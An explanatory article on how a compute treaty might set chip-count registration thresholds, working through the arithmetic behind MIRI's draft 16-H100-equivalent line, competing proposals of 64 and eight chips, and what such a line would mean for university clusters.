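# Choosing chip-count thresholds for registering AI clusters under a compute treaty

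## What a registration threshold measures and what it trades off

A compute treaty would cap the amount of computation that anyone on a member state's territory may use to train an AI model. No such treaty is in force. Inspectors enforcing one would need to know where the world's AI chips are, so the treaty would have to set a registration threshold, which is the number of chips an owner may hold in one place before declaring them. A threshold of a few dozen chips would cover university departments and ordinary firms that have no plans to build a leading AI model. A threshold of ten thousand would exempt all of them, but it would also let a government that means to cheat easily hide a great deal of computing power.

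The arithmetic behind the choice is short, though it rests on a handful of units that are easy to confuse.

### Counting operations and rating chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. A cluster is a group of accelerators that share a building or a network, so that they can work on one task together.

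Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a chip or cluster carries out each second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total FLOP used in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

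A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles, meaning how many bits store each one. Chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which are stored more exactly. An H100, for example, performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,978 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Two owners of identical machines could therefore accurately report speeds that differ by a factor of two.

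US export-control officials get round this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. The count excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers does 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, half of its 989 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it does 989 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and its TPP is again 2 × 989 × 8 = 15,824. The rating stays the same when the precision changes, as a legal definition requires.

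*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula. It is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI. The treaty expresses cluster size in H100-equivalents, each of which is a TPP of 15,824, whatever hardware supplies it.

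Dividing any other chip's TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents. If the threshold were 100 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of 1,582,400, an owner could hold 395 older chips with a TPP of 4,000 each without registering, but a 396th would put the cluster over the threshold. Small differences in the definition can change whether a cluster this close to the threshold must be registered. An online version of the MIRI draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, rounds the H100 up to 990 trillion FLOP/s and a TPP of 15,840. Under that version, 396 of the older chips would exactly equal the threshold, and the owner still wouldn't have to register them.

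H100-equivalents measure only computing speed, but training also depends on how much fast memory the chips have and how quickly they can pass data to one another. Scher and colleagues judge that these matter less than operations per second, although their draft also sets a limit on a cluster's memory.

### Limiting the run and registering the cluster

A treaty of this kind sets a training limit on the total computation, in FLOP, that a single training run can use. It also sets a registration threshold for the computing speed of a group of chips, which drafters can express in FLOP/s, TPP or H100-equivalents.

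Governments already have some experience with training limits, mostly as thresholds above which developers must report or test their models. As Pistillo and colleagues recount, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first such threshold, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union wrote a threshold into its AI Act in 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed it. The MIRI draft would instead ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than the 3 × 10^24 that China's DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

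Pistillo and colleagues favor regulating total FLOP because nobody can train a model without compute, the total is a plain number, and developers can estimate it before they start. They also count it as verifiable afterwards, which holds well enough for a company that keeps records and opens them to a regulator, but much less well for a government that wants to deceive its treaty partners. Total FLOP measures past computation, and from outside the building, a cluster that spent four months on weather models looks much like one that spent four months on a banned training run.

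The chips themselves are easier to track because they are expensive, few companies make them, they draw a lot of power and their sales leave records. A treaty can use the registration threshold to enforce the training limit. Inspectors monitor every cluster above the threshold and check what its owner runs on it. They don't check smaller clusters, which would take impractically long to reach the training limit. Scher and colleagues give this reason for capping the operations per second of unmonitored hardware, on which an illegally large run would be "infeasibly slow".

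Registration therefore applies to many operators who will never break the training limit. A hospital group with 1,000 accelerators for reading scans may never start a run near 10^24 FLOP. It would still have to register under a threshold of 100 accelerators, because the threshold is based on what a violator could do with the cluster.

A threshold also needs a rule about which chips count as one cluster. Without that rule, the owner of 200 chips could put them on two floors of the same building and call them two clusters of 100.

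### Two formulas

Two pieces of arithmetic connect the numbers. The first gives the time that a cluster needs to reach the training limit:

Time to reach the limit = training limit ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it delivers in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so utilisation is always below 100%.

The second gives the number of separate places in which a state would have to keep chips if it wanted to stay under the threshold at each of them:

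Sites needed = compute to keep undeclared ÷ registration threshold

A cluster of 100 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation delivers 100 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5, or about 9.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It would take roughly 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days, to reach a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the registration threshold is 100 H100-equivalents, a government that wants to hide 10,000 of them would need to spread them across 100 sites.

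The same sums for other thresholds, with the other assumptions unchanged:

| Registration threshold (H100-equivalents) | Time for one cluster of that size to reach 10^24 FLOP | Sites needed to hide 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 years | 1,000 |
| 100 | 117 days | 100 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 |

Lowering the threshold tenfold makes both the wait and the number of sites ten times larger. The training limit affects only the wait. If drafters want an unregistered cluster to need at least a year to reach the training limit, they can set the threshold at about 32 H100s for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 320 for 10^25 and 3,200 for 10^26. So it makes little sense to call a threshold of 1,000 chips strict or lax without knowing the training limit it protects.

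The answer also depends on assumptions about the chips. Scher and colleagues describe 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation as "realistic but optimistic", meaning optimistic for the developer. At 16-bit precision, the 100 chips would take 234 days instead of 117. The treaty also has to specify how to count operations. The MIRI definition uses either the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers can't do more operations before reaching the limit. If the treaty counted only 16-bit equivalents, two 8-bit operations would count as one, and the developer could do twice as many.

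A more serious limitation of the formulas is that the 117 days apply to one cluster working alone. The figure is therefore much more useful for judging a private owner who is tempted to break the rules than a state with a hundred sites. Such a state might try distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model over ordinary network connections. If the connections did not slow training, the state's 10,000 scattered chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, the same time as 10,000 chips at one site. In practice the connections do slow training, and the value of a low threshold depends partly on how much. The memory limit in the MIRI draft is an attempt to increase that slowdown.

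### Owners on one side, hidden chips on the other

Lowering the threshold brings in more owners. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, a threshold of 1,000 chips covers only owners who have spent about $31 million on accelerators, while a threshold of 100 covers those who have spent about $3 million, which a university or mid-sized company could afford. Each of these owners would have to file declarations and perhaps admit inspectors. Each harmless cluster also takes up inspection staff time that could go to a suspicious one. Pistillo and colleagues count it as an advantage of training limits that they leave small companies, universities and individual researchers alone. A registration threshold does not necessarily share that advantage, because it has to be low enough to stop a patient developer, who can use far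 fewer chips than the leading AI companies do.

A higher threshold leaves more room for dispersal, the practice of keeping undeclared chips at many sites that are each too small to require registration. At a threshold of 1,000, a government can put 10,000 H100-equivalents in ten buildings. Each building is lawful on its own, so an inspector who found one would have no violation to report. At a threshold of 100, the same government has to run a hundred sites, each with technicians who might talk and a power connection to explain.

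The weak point in this argument for a low threshold is that the government may ignore the threshold. It is then restrained by the detection limit, the size of the smallest undeclared site that inspectors or intelligence services could be expected to find. Scher and colleagues make the rough judgement that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If the detection limit is 1,000 chips and the registration threshold is 100, a government willing to break the rules could hide 10,000 chips in about eleven sites of just under 1,000 each. It would need the hundred sites from the second formula if it respected the threshold everywhere.

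Against a determined state, a threshold far below the detection limit adds less than the formula suggests, but it still helps. If a defector or a satellite image reveals an unregistered site with 500 chips, the state has violated a treaty with a threshold of 100 but not one with a threshold of 1,000. A low threshold also gives honest governments a legal basis for demanding reports from owners and sales records from chip distributors. Scher and colleagues expect states to use these to find the smaller clusters on their own territory. They concede that this may not be enough when a government deliberately undermines its own count, and in that case they rely on intelligence gathering and on inspections that one party can demand of another.

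The right threshold depends mostly on whom the treaty is meant to stop. Private developers have no intelligence service to help them hide and would struggle to run a hundred secret sites, so a fairly high threshold may be enough to stop them, provided that a single unregistered cluster is still too slow for prohibited training. Stopping a state with a large stock of undeclared chips requires a lower threshold and some confidence that inspectors can find sites of about that size.

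### Where treaty talks stand

Governments have not begun to negotiate chip-count thresholds, at least in public. The closest they have come is the dialogue that the United States and China announced after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry described an exchange on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and setting up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

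The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced a little more, but nothing on chips. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details of their content, timing or how the two countries would apply them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

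According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September summit that its limited results may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship can bear. Britain wants a wider agreement at the G20 summit it will host in Manchester in November 2027. The prime minister has proposed four safeguards, listed in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of developers, and benefit to the public. Independent assessment could one day involve counting chips, but the proposal includes no compute limit or cluster register. Treaty text with a threshold has to come from private drafts such as MIRI's.

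## The 16-chip line in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft in November 2025 and has since revised it, but the registration threshold has stayed at 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues kept that figure in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

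The treaty would begin as a deal between the United States and China, and other countries would join later. An Executive Council, made up at first of just those two governments, would make the main decisions. A technical body under it would keep the register of chips, oversee large training runs and propose changes to the numerical limits. Scher and colleagues offer all their numbers as best guesses that need more study, but they show how they arrived at 16, so anyone can redo the calculation with different assumptions.

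### The limits on training

The draft does not regulate training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. A developer who plans a larger run would have to report it to the technical body in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only training methods on an approved list. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

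The draft sets a lower ban, at 10^23 FLOP, on post-training, which is any further training of a model after its initial training run. It also counts all new training of models that existed before the treaty as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty could not take them back and could only try to stop people from improving them much.

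MIRI's team chose the 10^24 FLOP threshold more out of caution than calculation. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligent system, so the team set the ban's threshold well below the computation used to train the leading models of the time, which they did not think were dangerous yet. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computation, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much.

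They also allowed for the treaty taking effect one or two years later. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model about as good as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

These arguments support a low limit, but they would fit 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 FLOP about as well as 10^24, and the authors say they are not tied to the figure. They describe the limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts. Any registration threshold they derive from the ban carries the same uncertainty.

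### What counts as one cluster

The draft's term for a cluster above the registration threshold is a covered chip cluster. To decide whether an owner has one, an inspector first has to work out which chips belong together. Chips form a single cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second
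- they are networked to perform work together

The inspector then adds up the speeds of the chips. If the total is more than 16 H100-equivalents (a TPP of 253,184), the cluster is covered. The latest version of the draft applies a similar test to the chips' total memory.

Scher and colleagues give examples including three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. They also list Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 (a single rack with 72 newer chips) and Huawei's much larger CloudMatrix 384.

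Two eight-chip servers hold exactly 16 H100s. Their owner doesn't have to register, because the definition covers only clusters of more than 16. A third server brings the total to 24, which is over the line. The wording is loose at exactly 16, because a later article exempts chips with a capacity of less than 16. The two-server cluster therefore falls under neither the definition nor the exemption.

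Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. Two friends with a few chips each in different houses therefore don't form a cluster just because they are both online. Two offices with ten H100s each and a 100-gigabit line between them count as one cluster, even if they never use the line for AI. If the line carried only one gigabit per second, the offices would count as separate until they ran a job across it. This last condition closes an obvious gap, but an inspector can't check it by counting hardware because it depends on how the owners use their chips.

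The draft also forbids governments from breaking up clusters to avoid the threshold and owners from rotating unregistered chips among sites to evade monitoring.

The definition still needs to specify how close together chips must be to count as being in the same place, and whether it matters who owns them. If a commercial data centre rents space to three firms with one eight-chip server each, a literal reading treats the servers as one covered cluster of 24 chips. That reading is sensible because a government could otherwise stay under the threshold by registering every server to a different shell company. But somebody would then have to decide which of the three firms files the declaration.

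### Where 16 comes from

The derivation uses the first formula from the previous section, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. Sixteen H100s deliver 16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or two years.

Scher and colleagues conclude that people could reach the lower limit with undeclared chips, but that reaching the banned level would be "somewhat impractical." MIRI adds that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might detect it.

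The authors don't derive the two years from anything else. It is their judgement of how long a wait would put people off. Turning the formula round shows how much the answer depends on it:

Chips allowed = training limit ÷ (waiting time × speed per chip × utilisation)

The table gives the result for a ban at 10^24 FLOP and H100s that work with 8-bit numbers.

| Wait before an unregistered cluster reaches 10^24 FLOP | 30% utilisation | 50% utilisation | 80% utilisation |
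|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 107 chips | 64 chips | 40 chips |
| 1 year | 53 | 32 | 20 |
| 2 years | 27 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 years | 13 | 8 | 5 |

Utilisation affects the threshold less than the length of the wait does. At only 30% utilisation, somebody with 16 chips would need more than three years. Lengthening the wait from six months to four years cuts the threshold from 64 chips to eight.

An owner with two servers who started training on the treaty's first day could reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP before the third year. That may seem soon for a treaty expected to last for decades, but a model trained with that much compute and the methods of 2025 would probably be no better than DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download. Sixteen chips is therefore a fairly safe threshold for a single patient owner. The danger comes from owners who pool many such clusters or find better methods in the meantime.

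The 16-chip line protects the other two training limits much less well:

| Limit in the draft | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Chips that would need two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: larger runs need approval | 7.3 days | 0.16 |
| 10^23 FLOP: larger post-training runs are banned | 73 days | 1.6 |
| 10^24 FLOP: all larger runs are banned | 2 years | 16 |

The 16-chip line does not protect the post-training ban at 10^23 FLOP (the middle row) well. Someone with two unregistered servers could download an existing model and break the ban by post-training it for more than 73 days. Scher and colleagues calculate the times for 10^22 and 10^24 but not for 10^23. If a banned run should take at least two years, the threshold would have to be a single H100 to protect the post-training ban.

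The approval rule has a similar gap. In two years, the same owner could carry out a hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP, the most allowed without approval, without an inspector knowing. Approval is partly meant to catch developers who use new algorithms, which they would naturally try out in small runs. MIRI thinks that whatever 16 chips can train in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk. To address the remaining risk, it relies on a ban on research into stronger AI, enforced through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which makes enforcing the ban more feasible than it sounds.

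The 16-chip threshold also depends on that research ban being effective, because any fixed chip count would soon be too high without it. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, the size of cluster that inspectors need to monitor shrinks at the same rate. Sixteen chips would become about five after one year, fewer than two after the second and less than one after the third. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the threshold would fall to one ordinary PC after roughly four or five years. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers wrong in itself, and perhaps impossible. They also report that recent progress looks faster than threefold.

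### The other reasons for 16

Scher and colleagues want the threshold to leave hobbyists and consumers alone. They argue that very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, and that nobody will cross the line "by having a few old gaming consoles laying around". By MIRI's comparison with consumer hardware, it would take between 48 and 160 ordinary PCs in one place to equal 16 H100s. The claim seems right for private individuals but has little bearing on institutions, as the comparison with a university lab suggests.

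The $500,000 price is also a 2025 figure. The threshold is a fixed amount of computing speed, so it becomes cheaper to reach as chips improve. If the cost of an H100-equivalent halved, a buyer would reach it with $250,000. A drafter who cared mainly about sparing individuals would need to raise the threshold over time, while one who cared about safety would have reason to lower it as algorithms improve.

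The authors also chose 16 partly because small clusters are harder for inspectors to find than large ones, so still lower thresholds would be increasingly infeasible to enforce. This explains why they didn't go lower, but it doesn't favour 16 over 100 or 1,000, which inspectors could enforce more easily. MIRI accepts that practical monitoring concerns favour higher thresholds and says that the team gave this little weight. It also admits that a 16-chip line "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

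So the treaty would contain a rule that its drafters doubt they could check. The rule could still be reasonable, because most owners obey registration laws without being inspected. But the protection implied by the two-year calculation covers only clusters that owners declare or inspectors discover. A hidden cluster of 160 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks, whatever the threshold was.

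Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body might have to lower the threshold to, say, eight H100-equivalents. Its director-general could do this at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council acts by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China, so either could block approval. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, would require only a majority of a 15-member council.

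Thirty days is very little time to find clusters of nine to sixteen chips, given that the draft allows governments 120 days to locate and register larger ones when the treaty takes effect.

Halving the threshold would double the time needed for a banned run from two years to four, and it would double the number of sites a cheating government needs. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, each halving offsets only about seven and a half months of progress. It would work as a single correction after an unexpected discovery, but the technical body would have to repeat it almost twice a year to keep up with the ordinary trend.

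### The proposal for 64 chips

Soon after the draft appeared, a reader objected online that a threshold of 16 chips was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need about 1,980 years to match such a run. The reader argued that since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the treaty should tolerate somewhat smaller ones.

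The reader then calculated how many chips a developer would need to match the leading models in 50 years. If algorithms were ten times better than those of 2025, this would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 64 H100s running for 50 years.

One of the draft's authors replied that most of the disagreement came from the training limit. The reader was using the largest run in the world as the benchmark, while the treaty would ban everything above 10^24 FLOP, a limit 500 times lower. The author also recommended assuming 8-bit numbers, since developers had begun to train with them. This roughly doubles the speed of each chip, so the 1,980 years fall to about 1,000 and the reader's 64 chips to 32.

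A 64-chip threshold looks much less cautious when compared with the draft's own ban, because 64 chips using 8-bit numbers would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. The reader's calculation is sound for someone who believes that models at the 2025 frontier are harmless and will remain so. MIRI's team agrees that these models are harmless, but suspects they were already close to some dangerous abilities, such as carrying out AI research on their own. The team would also rather stop too early than too late.

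The weakest assumption in the proposal is that algorithms will improve only tenfold over 50 years. Another reader remarked that they had improved far more than that in the past 50. At threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, so the assumption could hold only if a research ban worked almost perfectly. A further comment pointed out that 16 chips don't have enough memory for a frontier training run, which supports the view that a small cluster is less dangerous than its speed suggests.

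A more radical objection concerned enforcement. Its author thought it possible to build a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day, and concluded that a treaty should not depend on policing computation at that scale. If a superintelligence can be built with that little computation, thresholds of 16, 64 and 1,000 chips are all useless. MIRI's post does not rule this out, but the team gambles that nobody could build one even with 10^22 FLOP, a hundred times more, and some illicit research.

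### The eight GPUs in the book

The best-known version of the idea, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, uses a smaller number. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity, and it proposes that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs (graphics processing units) of 2024 without international monitoring. The H100 is a GPU, and eight H100s fill one server.

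Reviewers disliked the proposal. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, the more mainstream AI safety organisations think the authors' policies could not be implemented and would ruin the world economy if they were. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, lists the limit alongside the book's calls to criminalise AI research and sabotage rogue data centres.

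The economic complaint applies more to the programme as a whole than to the threshold of eight. A company could still own 100,000 GPUs under monitoring, and the draft treaty would let it keep running existing models. Most of the cost would come from the bans on large training runs and on research, and it would be much the same with a threshold of eight, 16 or 100. The complaint about implementation is harder to answer, given what MIRI concedes about finding 16 chips.

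Other readers argued about what sort of hardware the book was referring to. One warned that "more than eight GPUs" will make most people picture the graphics cards in gaming PCs. The book's online material says that an H100 needs the cooling and power of a data centre and handles AI work tens to thousands of times faster than a standard computer's main processor. Critics called that comparison misleading, because the limit would affect owners of powerful graphics cards first.

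A contributor to the online material partly agreed, writing that the best consumer GPUs are probably less than ten times slower than an H100 and that some desktop GPUs Nvidia markets for AI are within a factor of three. The contributor expected a treaty to control those desktop models. If each is worth a third of an H100, 24 of them equal the book's limit and 48 equal the draft's. Few hobbyists own that many, but an animation studio might have them spread across its desks, and the rule about chips in the same place would count them together.

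In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares defend a limit of eight unmonitored H100s per person. They accept that something would be lost, but say that if the limit is too low, a few people have trouble with interesting projects, while if it is too high, everyone dies. They add that the rule would affect only people who spend at least $270,000 on nine H100s. They see no point in trying to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes dangerous.

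Anyone who accepts their premise has a strong reason to choose a low number, but not eight in particular. By the same reasoning, four would be better than eight and one better than four, since the burden of each would also be small compared with extinction. The reasons not to go lower are the cost of enforcement and the number of people affected, and the argument includes no figure for either. It also depends on the assumption that too high a limit would be fatal, which many of the book's critics dispute.

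A footnote on the website If Anyone Builds It explains why the book's limit is eight chips and the draft treaty's is 16. It describes eight as clearly safe and 16 as "likely still safe for some time yet". By the arithmetic above, eight chips would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 16 would take two.

### The same two years with a higher ban

Existing laws set much higher training-compute thresholds than MIRI does. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest developers, sets its threshold at 10^26. A commenter on MIRI's post warned that politicians might dismiss a ban at 10^24 when current rules don't treat such models as especially risky. The commenter also suspected that legislators had picked their numbers for political feasibility. MIRI's team replied that it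 had concentrated on safety and hoped its analysis would help regulators too.

If a treaty set its ban at one of the higher figures and kept the two-year wait, the registration threshold would rise in proportion. The costs below assume the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100.

| Ban on training above | Cluster that needs two years | Cost of that cluster | Sites needed to hide 10,000 H100-equivalents |
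|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | $500,000 | 625 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 H100s | $5 million | 63 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 H100s | $50 million | 7 |

A threshold of 1,600 chips would exempt almost every university from registration. Sites just below it would be easier to find than 16-chip ones, but they would still be about a sixth the size of the 10,000-chip sites that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate. The threshold would also come with a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP, which would stop very little that developers had done before the treaty. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, of which GPT-4 was the first. The ban would let developers repeat many of those runs with better algorithms than GPT-4's developers had.

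If a cluster at the threshold should need two years to reach the banned amount of training compute, the reader's 64-chip threshold would fit a ban at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek-R1 used, and the book's eight-GPU threshold would fit a ban at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

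## What the 16-chip line would ask of universities and businesses

Universities and companies buy servers, usually with eight accelerators each, and rarely count their computers in H100-equivalents. The number of servers that crosses the draft's threshold changes with every generation of chip. An owner can have two H100 servers without registering, but would have to register a single server of the next generation.

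### Which machines cross the line

A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or fast memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of fast memory, or 80 GB each.

To rate a newer server, its owner has to find the right speed on the specification sheet. Makers often advertise the speed a chip reaches when it skips zeros, but the treaty's formula doesn't count that gain. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) lists an eight-GPU server at 72 petaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers with the gain and 36 without it. The lower figure is 36,000 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000 × 8 = 288,000. Dividing by 15,824 gives 18.2 H100-equivalents. An owner who used the higher figure by mistake would report 36.4.

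The same arithmetic for other common machines:

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Fast memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-GPU H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, exactly at both limits |
| Three eight-GPU H100 servers | 24 | 1,920 GB | Yes |
| Two eight-GPU H200 servers | 16 | about 2,200 GB | Yes, on memory |
| Three eight-GPU A100 servers | 7.6 | 1,920 GB | Yes, on memory |
| One eight-GPU B200 server | 18.2 | 1,440 GB | Yes |
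| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 182 | 13,400 GB | Yes |
| 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards | 16.1 | 1,216 GB | Yes, on speed |

*Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs*, from the server vendor Exxact, gives the figures for the H200 and the older A100, and Nvidia's *DGX GB200* gives those for the rack. A single rack is so far over the line that small disagreements about its speed don't matter. At 50% utilisation, it would reach the 10^24 FLOP ban in 64 days.

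Some chips' ratings depend on the number format. The B300, a later version of the B200, does 4-bit arithmetic unusually fast, so an eight-GPU server comes to about 27 H100-equivalents on 4-bit numbers and about 18 on 8-bit numbers. The draft doesn't specify which format to use. This makes no difference to a buyer of the server, because Nvidia lists its memory as 2.1 TB, which is over the limit on its own.

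A MIRI colleague of the people who wrote the draft proposed the memory limit to make it harder to train a large model across many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, expects the limit to impose a "minimal collateral burden", because research workstations, rendering farms and Nvidia's DGX servers all fall well below it. Rahman gives a DGX server's memory as 640 GB, which is right for the A100 and H100 models. A B200 server has more than twice that, and Nvidia says an eight-GPU server with its newer Rubin chips has 2.3 TB.

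Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register. This figure contradicts the 1,280 GB limit that Rahman recommends in the same paper, and seems to come from the paper's example of a cluster of 50 A100s.

The memory limit covers weaker and less expensive clusters when the chips are older. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's speed but the same 80 GB of memory, so a third eight-GPU server puts its owner over the line. At the $7,000 per chip that Rahman assumes, the 24 chips in those three servers cost $168,000, about a third of the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give as the price of 16 H100s.

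A few dozen high-end gaming cards in one place would cross the 16-chip line. Without the gain from skipping zeros, an RTX 5090 does 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. That is 0.42 of an H100, so the 38th card would cross the line. For the previous top model, the RTX 4090, the 48th card would cross it, based on the 8-bit speeds in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*.

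A university's computer-graphics lab might have 40 gaming cards in one room, and the rule about chips in the same place would make that room a covered cluster. People who play games at home would not be affected, because reaching the line would take 38 cards, which would draw about 22 kilowatts. An annex would settle which chips count as AI chips, though the draft treaty already includes GPUs and hardware that could be repurposed for AI.

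### Three university clusters

Stanford's researchers share Marlowe, a cluster of 248 H100s, according to *Marlowe*, a page by the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Technical Specifications* list 32 machines with four H100s each. The Texas A&M University System's *Hardware Specifications* describe a larger cluster, VISION, with 760 H200s in 95 servers.

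| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Fast memory | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Hardware faults per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 128 | 12 TB | 91 days | 22 |
| Marlowe | 248 | 20 TB | 47 days | 43 |
| VISION | 760 | 107 TB | 15 days | 133 |

The times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. The fault figures are estimates based on the rate that Rahman cites for Meta's training of Llama 3.1, one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours.

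All three clusters exceed the 16-chip and 100-chip thresholds, but none is fast enough to reach a 1,000-chip threshold. If drafters raised the memory limit in proportion, to 80 TB, VISION would still have to register because its H200s have much more memory than H100s.

The drafters have reason to want clusters like these on the register, because someone with control of Marlowe could complete a banned run in under seven weeks if nobody were checking. Stanford couldn't avoid registering by calling each server a separate cluster. The draft treats servers connected at more than 25 gigabits per second as one cluster, and Stanford Research Computing's *Marlowe Tech Specs* lists a 400-gigabit network shared by the machine's 31 servers.

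The training limits would also affect ordinary research on these machines. Stanford gives faculty members who are new to Marlowe 5,000 free GPU-hours, according to Stanford University IT's *Unlock Marlowe's Potential for Breakthrough Research*. With 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, that is about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A new professor who used the whole allowance on one model would pass the draft's 10^22 limit a little over halfway through, so the run would need the American and Chinese inspectors' approval before it began. With 16-bit numbers, the allowance comes to about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and the run would not need approval.

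### What a covered owner would have to do

The draft makes governments responsible for reporting. Stanford would declare its cluster to an American authority, which would pass the information to the treaty's technical body. Stanford's staff would still deal directly with the international inspectors who came to check the cluster.

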